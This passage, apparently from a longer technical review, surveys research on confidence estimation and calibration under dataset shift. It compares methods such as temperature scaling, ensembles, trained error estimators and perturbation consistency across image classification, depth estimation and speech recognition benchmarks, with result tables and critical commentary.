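Checking whether a classifier is well calibrated on a target dataset requires labels, which are expensive to collect for new data. With images, experimenters can avoid this expense by blurring or rotating the pictures in a labeled test set by a known amount and keeping the old labels, since a blurred picture of a cat still shows a cat. They then run a trained classifier on each version and compare its accuracy with its average confidence. Accuracy usually falls as the distortion gets stronger, and confidence tends to fall more slowly. The gap between accuracy and average confidence is a lower limit on the expected calibration error (ECE), because overconfidence in one confidence bin can cancel underconfidence in another in the overall averages, but not in the ECE.

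### Distortions of known strength

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues ran what was, to their knowledge, the first rigorous large-scale comparison of confidence estimates on shifted data. They rotated the handwritten digits in MNIST or moved them sideways in steps. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, they applied 16 types of distortion at five strengths each, which made 80 altered versions of each test set. They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers from a separate dataset, SVHN. No CIFAR-10 class is right for a house number, so that test could only show whether the networks spread their probabilities across the classes.

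They compared the plain top probability with temperature scaling (fitted on undistorted images), dropout, and ensembles of ten networks. They also tested stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one, and versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they apply only to the network's last layer. The table shows the ECE of five of these methods across the altered versions. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

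| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain top probability | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling more than halved the median error on CIFAR-10, but its error was still above 0.180 on a quarter of the altered versions. On the quarter of versions where it did best, its error was 0.022 or less, slightly better than the ensemble's 0.031. The ensemble's lead comes from the harder versions. On ImageNet, the upper quartile of the ensemble's error was less than half that of any other method.

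The difference makes sense because temperature scaling uses one temperature, fitted on clean images, and does not lower confidence further on distorted ones. An ensemble members' predictions tend to differ more on a distorted image, which lowers their average confidence without anyone having to know that the image is distorted. Size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage, since calibration at medium and high distortion did not improve when Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks. Adding members helped up to 50, but five gave most of the gain, with about five times the computation and storage of one network.

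Variational inference had by far the best Brier score on heavily shifted digits, despite having the worst accuracy on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, however, its median ECE was 0.064, worse than both dropout and ensembles, and Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet. The ranking changed again on house numbers, where temperature scaling spread its probabilities the most. A developer who had tested only on house numbers might have picked temperature scaling, which fell well behind ensembles on badly distorted photographs.

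They also tested models on data other than images. For a model that predicts ad clicks, they randomly replaced category labels to simulate turnover in the categories. Temperature scaling made calibration worse on this data, with a median ECE of 0.113, compared with 0.097 for the unmodified model. They also tested a classifier of bacterial DNA on a mix of sequences from familiar bacteria and from bacteria it had never seen. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with confidence of 0.9 or higher were correct.

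### Shifts that came with the data

In use, an image classifier is more likely to receive images from a new camera, country or hospital than artificially blurred ones. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested calibration under such shifts, training 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical. They trained the mammography classifiers on images from one type of scanner and tested them on images from others. For chest X-rays, the shift was from one public collection to another; for retinal images, from American images to French and Indian ones; and for tissue slides, to two hospitals outside the training set. The non-medical tasks covered wildlife cameras in new places, new varieties of familiar classes (two datasets), and a shift from photographs to sketches, clip art and other kinds of picture.

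Roschewitz and colleagues' most useful finding for single models is that calibrators had the lowest errors under shift when fitted on both ordinary held-out images and photographs of textures unrelated to any of the tasks. This held across all eight datasets. They used about a tenth as many textures as ordinary images, and labelled each texture with the same probability for every class, 1/C for C classes. After accounting for the use of textures, they found no significant difference between the calibrators, and plain temperature scaling did at least as well as an energy-based method designed for shifted data.

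Pictures of textures can help with mammograms because, in temperature scaling, they can only push the temperature up. The fit on them improves as the predicted probabilities become more equal. A higher temperature lowers confidence on every image, shifted or not. This corrects overconfidence on the target but makes confidence scores too low on the source if they were right there before. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on several datasets, where calibrators fitted with textures were much better on shifted images and sometimes substantially worse on ordinary ones.

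Training methods can also limit a model's confidence. Label smoothing lowers the target for the right class slightly below 1 and shares the remainder among all the classes, while entropy regularisation adds a reward for spread-out probabilities. Without recalibration, models trained with both had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets, and on the two datasets of new varieties their ECE was half that of ordinarily trained models. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than ordinary training.

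The 2025 results on ensembles largely agree with those of 2019. Ensembles of only three models were better calibrated than their members under shift, whichever calibrator was used. Ovadia and colleagues had compared temperature scaling and ensembling as alternatives, but Roschewitz and colleagues combined them. Scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted images, while scaling the average worked better on ordinary ones. Adding textures often worsened the ensembles' calibration, probably because averaging had already lowered their confidence and the textures lowered it too far.

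Foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data, have become available since 2019. Classifiers fine-tuned from them were substantially better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. Size does not explain the difference, since larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones. However, the pretraining data may already include sketches or clip art, which would make some of the "shifted" images less new to the fine-tuned models than to the others.

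Roschewitz and colleagues recommend starting from a foundation model, training several classifiers, applying temperature scaling to each and then averaging them. Someone who can use only one model should include some unrelated images when fitting the temperature. Much of the weakness found in temperature scaling in 2019 came from fitting it on source data alone, although a single temperature still cannot suit both source and target data if they need different amounts of correction.

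### Does the ranking survive?

All these results concern calibration, but a system that passes doubtful images to a person depends more on ranking, which Kalita and Singh (2026) measured separately in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*. For 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the top probability separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.920 on ordinary images and 0.835 over 19 types of corruption at five strengths. Ranking was worse on the corrupted images but still far better than random guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

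The benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues tests whether a more elaborate score would rank predictions better. It compares methods from several research communities that had rarely compared their work. The table below gives some of the results for convolutional networks, the standard design for image models before transformers. Each figure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, as a percentage, and lower is better. The first number in each cell is for the ordinary test set and the second is for the shifted one. With Deep Gamblers, the classifier learns a score for withholding its answer during training.

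| Score | CIFAR-10, corrupted | Objects, new varieties | Tissue slides, new hospitals | Wildlife cameras, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.6 → 9.3 | 0.8 → 17.5 | 1.0 → 14.3 | 6.2 → 7.0 |
| Top probability, averaged over dropout | 0.5 → 8.1 | 0.8 → 17.3 | 0.7 → 15.1 | 5.3 → 6.6 |
| ConfidNet | 0.5 → 8.9 | 0.8 → 17.6 | 0.5 → 13.2 | 14.3 → 14.4 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.5 → 8.9 | 1.1 → 18.5 | 0.4 → 21.8 | 10.1 → 8.9 |

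ConfidNet, the separately trained estimator, beat the plain top probability on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on slides from new hospitals, but it let through about twice as many errors on the wildlife pictures. Deep Gamblers was the best of the four on ordinary slides and the worst on shifted ones. None of the methods from the literature beat the top probability across the whole range of shifts, so Jaeger and colleagues call the top probability the best overall. The increases within each row are mostly a poor guide to ranking, because this measure also goes up when the classifier makes more mistakes.

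In the table, averaging over dropout improves on the plain top probability for three of the four shifted test sets, but the benefit also depends on the classifier. With a vision transformer, a newer type of network, averaging raised the figure from 1.0% to 1.8% for corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 6.3% to 30.4% for slides from new hospitals. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best on images of a completely different kind, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, but generally did worse than the top probability on corrupted images and new varieties.

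Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, reached a similar conclusion using AUROC instead of risk-coverage curves, to keep the classifiers' accuracy out of the comparison. Across six medical datasets, none of the eight alternatives consistently beat the top probability. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but did not consistently improve the ranking of predictions by confidence, so their better calibration does not imply that they detect errors better. The benchmark provides little evidence about shift because it was designed to test errors on familiar data, although in one of the six datasets the training and test images came from different clinics. Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark that tested medical classifiers under realistic shifts, in which no single score was best in every setting.

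More recent work reports improvements. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first found that many popular methods for calibration and for detecting unfamiliar inputs made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Calibration methods often only match average confidence to accuracy, and detection methods can lower confidence on correct predictions. Their own method steers training towards "flat minima", settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the network's performance, and they report that it detects errors better, including under covariate shift. Jaeger and colleagues compared ways of scoring a classifier's predictions, whereas Zhu and colleagues changed how the classifier is trained, so the findings don't conflict. Changing the training may be the more promising way to rank correct predictions above wrong ones.

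### Small perturbations as a second opinion

Another way to estimate confidence is to change the input slightly and check whether the prediction stays the same. If a two-degree rotation changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog", the first prediction was probably unreliable. Kalita and Singh tested a score based on six mild changes: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression.

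consistency = ½ × (share of changes that keep the label) + ½ × (1 − average change in top probability)

The score takes seven runs of the network per image, and in tests it was 8 to 15 times slower to compute than the top probability. On ordinary images it also performed worse in every family of models. For the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, its AUROC was 0.904, against 0.920 for the top probability.

Their explanation starts from the margin, the lead of the top logit over the runner-up. For the label to change, the top logit must fall by some amount a and a rival must rise by some amount b, and together these must make up the margin. Since a + b is never more than √2 × √(a² + b²), a label can change only if

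margin ≤ √2 × size of the change in the logits

The original output already contains the margin, so perturbing an image adds information only if, among images with the same original logits, the logits change more for those the network misclassifies than for those it classifies correctly. Kalita and Singh tested this by sorting images into ten groups by margin. Within the groups, the size of the change separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. Perturbing ordinary images therefore added almost no information.

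On noisy images, by contrast, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the consistency score had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blur was the most informative of the six changes, reaching an AUROC of 0.878 when used alone, against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the prediction changes, the noise was probably responsible for the original prediction. On images that were already blurred, the consistency score was worse than the margin by about 0.04.

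A developer who combines consistency with confidence has to learn how much weight to give each. On noisy images, adding the consistency measures raised AUROC by 0.13 with labelled examples of the same corruption, by 0.067 with examples of other types of noise, and by 0.002 with examples of every kind of corruption except noise. In the same experiment for blur, adding them made the ranking worse. The consistency measures do add information, but a developer needs labelled data from something close to the actual shift to benefit from it.

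### What altered copies can stand in for

If one type of image corruption poorly predicts the effects of another, it may also poorly predict the effects of shifts that nobody designed. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* by trying to predict a classifier's accuracy on a whole new dataset without labels. They measured how far each altered version of ImageNet was from the original and fitted a line relating that distance to the loss of accuracy. They then applied the line to other distortions and to newly collected images of ImageNet classes, including video frames, sketches, artistic renditions and a new set of photographs collected to imitate the original dataset.

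Several of their distances compare the network's internal features on the two sets of images. Fréchet distance, for example, compares the averages and the spread of those features. Their own proposal, the difference of confidences, ignores the features:

difference of confidences = average confidence on the source − average confidence on the target

The table shows how far the predicted accuracy was from the true accuracy, on average, for a range of classifiers. An error of 0.05 is five percentage points.

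| Basis of the prediction | Other distortions | Newly collected images |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no loss of accuracy | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Average confidence on the target | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.039 | at least 0.092 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.039 | 0.050 |

Fréchet distance predicted accuracy on other distortions as well as the difference of confidences did. On newly collected images, it did no better than using the average confidence as the predicted accuracy, a weakness that tests on distortions alone would have missed. The distortions lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 33 points on average and the new datasets by 23, so the weakness can't be explained by the new datasets being more severe. Fréchet distance probably did worse on them because it measures how different the images are, not how much the difference lowers accuracy, and the relationship between the two may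 not be the same for sketches as for blur and noise.

Average confidence is still informative because it falls when accuracy falls, even if not by enough. Subtracting the target dataset's average confidence from the source's removes any overconfidence already present on the source, and the fitted line can correct for a drop in confidence that is too small. This helps estimate accuracy on a whole dataset but doesn't correct the confidence scores of individual predictions.

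Calibration research has had the same problem with distortions. The energy-based method that Roschewitz and colleagues tested had led earlier comparisons on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. On their realistic shifts, it lost its advantage once temperature scaling could also use the unrelated images that the energy-based method relied on. Another method, which adjusts the temperature according to an image's distance from familiar ones, helped on the mammograms, made some calibrators worse on the tissue slides and had little effect on several other datasets. Roschewitz and colleagues also caution that recalibrating on deliberately corrupted images can help only to the extent that the corruptions resemble the actual shift.

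Altered copies are still useful for showing that calibration can fail even when the right answers stay fixed, for seeing how quickly it fails, and for comparing methods on exactly the same pictures. But distorting the pixels doesn't change the mix of classes. Kalita and Singh found that this mix mattered in a set of retinal scans, where 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images showed drusen, deposits under the retina. One of their networks recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers were as stable under small perturbations as its other answers. They could reproduce the effect artificially only by changing the class mix. After they removed 98% of the bird and cat pictures from CIFAR-10's training set, a network recognised 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, while its predictions for them stayed the same under 82% of the perturbations.

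For most classifiers, the difference of confidences estimated accuracy on newly collected images clearly better than average confidence did. Guillory and colleagues found that this advantage shrank sharply for classifiers trained on synthetically distorted images, and vanished for one of them. They suggest that distorted images were no longer a fair test of how such a classifier responds to unfamiliar images.

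The difference of confidences cannot predict accuracy well on every target, even when it is fitted on a fair set of distortions. In the earlier worked example, targets A and B both have an average confidence of 0.69, against 0.78 on the source. Subtracting the difference of 0.09 from the source accuracy of 78% predicts 69% for both, which is right for A and 20 points too high for B. A similar problem arises with ImageNet-A, a real dataset of unaltered photographs chosen because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. Accuracy on it was 87 points lower than on the ordinary images. The difference of confidences missed the true accuracy by 39 points on average when fitted on distortions, and by 29 points when fitted on the other newly collected datasets.

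## Trained estimators moved to another city or another kind of speech

In most of the image tests, the confidence score came from the classifier itself. A separately trained estimator also depends on what it has learned about the task model's errors in one dataset, and those errors may look different in another. Two studies from 2021 and 2022, one on speech and one on street scenes, measured how such estimators perform on new kinds of data. In both, the researchers froze the task model and trained the estimator to predict its errors. Newer speech models have since produced partly different results.

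### Depth estimation on new streets

The street-scene study, by Qu and colleagues, builds on an estimator called SLURP. Yu, Franchi and Aldea (2021), in *SLURP*, start with a frozen network that estimates depth from a single photograph. They then train a second network, which reads both the photograph and the estimated depth map, to predict the size of the error at each pixel. Its training target squeezes the error into the range from 0 to 1:

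target = tanh(λ × |predicted distance − true distance|)

Here λ is a constant that sets how quickly the target approaches 1. A low predicted error counts as high confidence. To compute AUROC, Yu and colleagues count a pixel as correct if the larger of the predicted and true distances is less than 1.25 times the smaller. Qu and colleagues describe this as a relative error under 25%.

Both groups trained on KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, and tested on other KITTI images and on Cityscapes, which shows streets in other, mostly German cities. The table gives the AUROC of SLURP and three alternatives. The deep ensemble combines three depth networks, each with its own trained error predictor. The last row shows the share of pixels that SLURP's depth network got right.

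| | KITTI | Cityscapes | Cityscapes after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.686 | 0.420 | 0.705 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.897 | 0.501 | 0.856 |
| ConfidNet, adapted to depth | 0.892 | 0.519 | 0.821 |
| SLURP | 0.895 | 0.400 | 0.849 |
| Pixels correct | 95.5% | 18.3% | 90.6% |

On Cityscapes, the deep ensemble's ranking was no better than guessing, and SLURP's was worse. SLURP's AUROC was 0.400, meaning that a randomly chosen correct pixel had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one only 40% of the time. Keeping only the high-scoring pixels would therefore be worse than choosing pixels at random. Reversing SLURP's scores would have given an AUROC of 0.600, but knowing to reverse them would have required labelled images from Cityscapes.

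The last row of the table is an important caveat, because the depth network itself had failed on Cityscapes, with an average error of 96% of the true distance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to KITTI's true distances, which cover only scattered points in the lower half of each image, and to the more complicated scenes in Cityscapes. The estimator was therefore scoring depth predictions that were wrong at four pixels in five. One possible reason for the reversed ranking is that the few correct pixels lay in places where the estimator had learned to give low confidence on KITTI, such as edges and distant objects, though neither paper tests this. AUROC also doesn't show whether SLURP's scores fell for all pixels, which would have been a useful warning. Neither paper measures calibration.

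Yu and colleagues' tests of the estimator's two inputs suggest that the photograph transferred less well than the depth map. On Cityscapes, an estimator given only the photograph had an AUROC of 0.344, compared with 0.446 for one given only the depth map. On KITTI, all the versions scored between 0.879 and 0.895, so a developer testing on this familiar data would have had little reason to worry about the photograph.

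The same pattern appears in optical flow, which estimates how far each pixel moves between two video frames. Yu and colleagues trained on FlyingChairs, a set of computer-generated images, and tested without fine-tuning on Sintel, an animated film, and on real KITTI footage. A photograph-only estimator fell from 0.944 on FlyingChairs to 0.586 on KITTI. The full SLURP estimator fell from 0.974 to about 0.90 on Sintel and 0.800 on KITTI, even though the flow network's average error was ten times as large on KITTI as on FlyingChairs. A task model can therefore get much worse on a new dataset without the estimator's ranking collapsing. A plain ensemble of three flow networks scored lower than SLURP on FlyingChairs, at 0.900, but higher on KITTI, at 0.904, so choosing between them on source data would have selected the weaker one for KITTI.

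### The same streets in fog and rain

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the depth network and the estimators on Cityscapes, then tested them on copies of its images with artificial fog or rain at three strengths. SLURP's AUROC was 0.849 in clear scenes, between 0.788 and 0.801 in one kind of weather, and between 0.847 and 0.857 in the other.

Qu and colleagues list the lower figures under fog and the higher ones under rain, but Yu and colleagues, who produced the figures, have them the other way round. *Uncertainty quantification for vision regression tasks*, Yu's thesis slides from 2023, keeps the original labels. Qu and colleagues probably swapped the headings for the whole table, because the methods they ran themselves show the same pattern as the figures they copied. If so, rain was the harder condition and fog made almost no difference.

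Weather reduced SLURP's AUROC by at most 0.061, while the move from KITTI to Cityscapes reduced it by 0.495. This fits Qu and colleagues' remark that shifts are generally more severe between datasets than within one. But the comparison is imperfect because the weather tests used models already fine-tuned on Cityscapes. Stronger weather also did not consistently reduce AUROC more, as AUROC was slightly higher in the strongest fog and rain than in the weakest.

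In the harder weather, the deep ensemble's score fell from 0.856 to between 0.746 and 0.767, and ConfidNet's fell from 0.821 to between 0.697 and 0.729. SLURP's score fell less than either. Ensembles had stayed better calibrated than other methods on distorted photographs in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, but that advantage did not extend to ranking here.

### Too few errors to learn from

The second difficulty that Qu and colleagues set out to solve is label imbalance. On the KITTI street scenes used for training, 99.8% of the task model's predictions were correct. An estimator could give every prediction a score of 0.998 and have an average cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for such scores, of only 0.014, compared with 0.69 for a score of 0.5. Learning to recognise the errors would then reduce the loss very little. Qu and colleagues point out that an estimator trained on such imbalanced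 data tends to be overconfident about wrong predictions.

The imbalance probably arises partly because the depth network had been trained on these images. It makes more errors on images it has not seen, getting 4.5% of pixels wrong on KITTI's test set. Yu describes a related problem for estimators that learn to predict the size of errors. When most errors are small and a few are very large, one kind of training loss pushes the estimator towards high confidence almost everywhere.

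The usual fixes are to weight errors more heavily in training or to show them to the estimator more often. Qu and colleagues tried both on SLURP, and AUROC on Cityscapes rose only from 0.400 to 0.402 with one and 0.404 with the other. The small gains are unsurprising because changing the proportion of errors, like the Bayes correction for label shift, affects calibration much more than how predictions are ranked. Repeating the same few errors also gives the estimator no new examples of errors.

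### Rehearsing a shift during training

Qu and colleagues address both problems by simulating shifts within the source dataset. Their method, which they call meta-learning, rewards the estimator during training for learning things that remain useful when the data change. It requires no target data.

Each training step uses two batches of source data, a "virtual training" batch and a "virtual testing" batch, that are deliberately made to differ. In odd-numbered steps, they differ in the proportion of correct predictions. Qu and colleagues choose this proportion for the testing batch at random, between 0 and 100 percent, so training regularly includes batches in which most predictions are wrong.

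In even-numbered steps, the training and testing batches differ in image style. Qu and colleagues use Matsuura and Harada's technique to sort the images into six groups, applying K-means clustering to the mean and standard deviation of every feature channel in the estimator's convolutional layers. The two batches come from different groups.

The estimator then takes a trial step on the training batch. With φ for its current weights, α for the size of the step and L for the loss on each batch, the trial weights φ′ are

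φ′ = φ − α × gradient of L_train(φ)

Next, the procedure measures how well the trial weights do on the testing batch. The trial weights are only a means of calculating that loss. The real update starts again from φ and changes it to reduce the sum of both losses:

minimise L_train(φ) + L_test(φ′)

In the paper's supplement, *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation (Supplementary)*, Qu and colleagues show why this differs from simply training on both batches. For a small step, the objective is approximately

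L_train(φ) + L_test(φ) − α × (gradient of L_train · gradient of L_test)

The dot product in the last term is large when both gradients point in the same direction. Minimising the objective therefore favours weights for which a change that helps on one group of images also helps on the other, rather than weights that encode a rule that only works for one visual style.

With training on KITTI, the full method raised SLURP's AUROC on Cityscapes from 0.400 to 0.601. Varying only the proportion of correct predictions gave 0.509, and varying only the images gave 0.524. The best combination of standard techniques that Qu and colleagues tried reached 0.431. These gains are large for a method that uses no data from the target dataset, but 0.601 is a weak ranking, far below the 0.898 the same estimator had on KITTI. Because SLURP's original ranking on Cityscapes was worse than chance, reversing its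 scores would have given 0.600, almost the same result.

Other experiments tested which parts of the method matter, using an estimator fine-tuned on Cityscapes and tested on clear Cityscapes images.

| Training method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SLURP alone | 0.849 |
| Trial step, but randomly chosen batches | 0.852 |
| Deliberately different batches, but no trial step (joint training) | 0.867 |
| Full method with two groups of images | 0.911 |
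| Full method with six groups | 0.933 |

Neither the trial step nor the different batches had much effect on their own. The gap between joint training and the full method is surprisingly wide, given that their objectives differ mainly by a term multiplied by α = 0.0005. Qu and colleagues report one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how stable the gap is.

The full method also scored well in fog and rain, with an AUROC between 0.909 and 0.938. Much of the improvement has little to do with weather, however, because AUROC also rose by 0.084 on clear images. It rose by less, 0.052 to 0.076, in the weather that had been easier for SLURP, and by more, 0.137 to 0.146, in the harder weather.

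The image-classification results provide even less evidence about shift within a dataset. Adding the method to ConfidNet raised AUROC from 0.9882 to 0.9891 on MNIST and from 0.9212 to 0.9226 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, applied to a different estimator, it raised AUROC from 0.737 to 0.786. Qu and colleagues did not introduce or measure a shift in these experiments, so the gains could equally come from handling label imbalance or from better training in general. A more direct test would keep one group of images out of training and measure the estimator on it, but Qu and colleagues used the groups only for training.

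*Towards More Reliable Confidence Estimation* (Qu, Foo and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel, and changed the update rule to favour flat minima. Zhu and colleagues, whose method also favours flat minima, observed that a classifier's ability to rank its own errors can overfit during training.

### From audiobooks to talks and telephone calls

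In a less extreme case, from speech recognition, the task model got worse on new data but still worked. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, used a recogniser trained on audiobooks, with 100 hours of transcribed recordings from LibriSpeech. They froze it and trained one estimator to estimate confidence in single words and another in whole utterances. Both took as input the recogniser's internal state and its probabilities for each piece of a word. Li and colleagues masked parts of the training audio so that the recogniser would make enough errors for the estimators to learn from.

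They tested the estimators on LibriSpeech, on recorded talks from TED-LIUM and on telephone conversations from Switchboard. The table compares the estimators with the recogniser's own softmax probabilities by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the confidence threshold where the share of wrong outputs accepted equals the share of correct outputs rejected. A rate of 0% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. Like AUROC, it depends only on how the scores rank the outputs.

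| Test data | Word error rate | Words: softmax | Words: trained | Utterances: softmax | Utterances: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (clean) | 2.7% | 21.6% | 16.4% | 42.0% | 21.5% |
| TED-LIUM | 9.4% | 24.1% | 18.3% | 47.7% | 23.2% |
| Switchboard | 28.3% | 20.2% | 18.6% | 36.6% | 28.4% |

The trained estimators ranked outputs better than softmax on all three datasets. Their advantage shrank on telephone calls, from 5.2 to 1.6 percentage points for words, but it did not reverse as SLURP's did on Cityscapes. One likely reason is that the recogniser still got roughly seven in ten words right on Switchboard. Another may be that the estimators take the recogniser's internal state as input instead of the raw recording. Similarly, the depth map transferred better than the photograph.

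Li and colleagues' other main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve for utterances, makes the damage look worse, but much of its fall reflects a less accurate recogniser. The area fell from 91.7% on LibriSpeech to 71.2% on TED-LIUM and 52.3% on Switchboard. Random scores would get an area equal to the share of utterances the recogniser transcribed perfectly, which was 69%, 28% and 17% on the same three datasets.

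Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, warn that confidence methods can't be compared across datasets when the recogniser's accuracy differs between them, because the estimator has a different set of errors to find. Their recogniser was trained on LibriSpeech, and its word probabilities were considerably worse at separating correct words from errors on some kinds of speech. Their AUROC was 0.824 on LibriSpeech, 0.800 on TED talks and 0.648 on Common Voice, a collection of short texts read aloud by volunteers.

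### Machine-made transcripts and a second language model

Li and colleagues assumed that a developer has recordings and written text from the new domain but no transcripts of the recordings. In their main remedy, the recogniser first transcribes the unaltered recordings, and these transcripts are treated as correct. It then transcribes masked versions of the same recordings, and the estimator learns to predict which words match the first transcripts. These examples made up a tenth of each training batch. The weakness is that a mistake the recogniser makes on both versions counts as correct.

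For the other remedy, Li and colleagues trained an extra language model on the text and gave the estimator the probability that this model assigned to each word. A language model trained on books may assign a low probability to an expression that is common in telephone calls, and the extra model's probability can correct for that.

On TED-LIUM, the machine-made transcripts reduced the equal error rate for words from 18.3% to 16.4%. The language model alone raised it slightly, to 18.6%, but using both lowered it to 16.1%. For utterances, each helped by itself, and together they lowered the rate from 23.2% to 19.2%. On Switchboard, using both lowered the rate from 18.6% to 14.8% for words and from 28.4% to 22.8% for utterances. The transcripts helped there even though the recogniser made many mistakes.

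Of the 200 Switchboard utterances with the highest softmax confidence, 57.5% were transcribed with at least one error. This share fell to 23% with the trained estimator and to 17% with both remedies. A developer who used the most confident transcripts as new training data would still include many faulty ones.

Calibration also improved. On TED-LIUM, ECE for words was 6.2% with softmax, 3.4% with the trained estimator and 1.9% after the remedies. On Switchboard the figures were 6.1%, 1.3% and 0.8%. But Li and colleagues first recalibrated every method on a labelled development set, so these figures don't show how miscalibrated the scores would have been without labels.

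A more accurate recogniser did not always make errors easier to detect. When Li and colleagues added unlabelled recordings from the new domains to the recogniser's pretraining, its word error rate on Switchboard fell from 28.3% to 24.2%, but the basic estimator's equal error rate rose slightly, from 18.6% to 19.0%. The two remedies still reduced the equal error rate to 16.8%.

### Larger and smaller estimators since 2025

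Li and colleagues' trained estimators beat softmax on every dataset they tried, but a wider test found that trained estimators can't be relied on to do so. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested estimators on transcripts from Whisper, a recogniser pretrained on 680,000 hours of audio. They trained one estimator of the older type, a separate module that uses features from the recogniser. They also fine-tuned copies of Whisper to score each word in a transcript, using both the recording and the transcript. All the training data came from the English part of Common Voice. The table shows AUROC on that dataset and on five of the eight others they tested.

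| Test data | Softmax | Separate module | Fine-tuned Whisper-tiny | Fine-tuned Whisper-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice (source) | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
| LibriSpeech (clean) | 0.783 | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.922 |
| Dinner-party conversations | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.865 | 0.898 |
| VoxPopuli (English) | 0.736 | 0.706 | 0.733 | 0.773 |
| Multilingual LibriSpeech, French | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.810 | 0.896 |
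| Multilingual LibriSpeech, Portuguese | 0.794 | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.863 |

By AUROC, the separate module did worse than softmax on five of the eight new datasets, even though Aggarwal and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms softmax. They suggest it may have learned patterns peculiar to Common Voice. The fine-tuned Whisper-large did best on every dataset, which they credit to its pretraining, although it is also by far the largest of the estimators. Whisper-tiny has fewer parameters than the separate module and still beat it on seven of the eight datasets, so size can't be the whole explanation.

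The fine-tuned models need only a recording and a transcript, so they can also estimate confidence in the output of a recogniser they were not trained on. On the harder part of LibriSpeech, Whisper-large had an AUROC of 0.938 for a commercial recogniser's words, compared with 0.862 for that recogniser's own confidence estimator.

Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, used a small estimator with about 600 parameters. Recognisers usually keep several candidate transcripts and choose the one with the best total score, so the chosen transcript can contain word pieces that were not the most probable at their position. Even when it is correct, a piece ranked second can't have a probability above one half, and one ranked third can't have a probability above one third. Softmax therefore gives such pieces too little confidence while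 giving others too much, and a single temperature can't correct both. The estimator takes as input each piece's score and rank, the four highest scores at that position, and the total scores of the pieces before and after it.

On LibriSpeech, the estimator reduced ECE for word pieces from 1.75% to 0.30%, and the error in the worst-calibrated bin from 20.0% to 4.5%. Jia and Van hamme report that it was also effectively calibrated on Common Voice, where the recogniser's word error rate was 45.8%, compared with 4.6% on LibriSpeech. Their results on noisy and conversational speech are weaker evidence about shift, because they fine-tuned the recogniser and trained the estimator on each kind before testing.

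Noise by itself is a within-dataset shift. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) measured its effect on Whisper using 400 sentences at 29 noise levels. Recognition got rapidly worse at signal-to-noise ratios below 0 decibels, where the noise is louder than the speech. Calibration stayed fairly stable until between −5 and −10 decibels, so confidence at first fell along with accuracy. In heavier noise, 10% to 20% of all word pieces were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7.

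Huo and colleagues trained a small network to find likely cases of overconfidence and apply temperature scaling only to those. In heavy noise, this cut ECE from 0.086 to 0.036, while using a separate temperature for each noise level reduced it only to 0.082. The equal error rate barely moved, from 28.8% to 27.8%, so the scores reflected how often Whisper was wrong more accurately without getting much better at showing where. They had also trained the network on the same type of noise at the same strengths as in the test, so it is unclear how well it would work on other types of noise.

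## Question-answering models tested on other question sets

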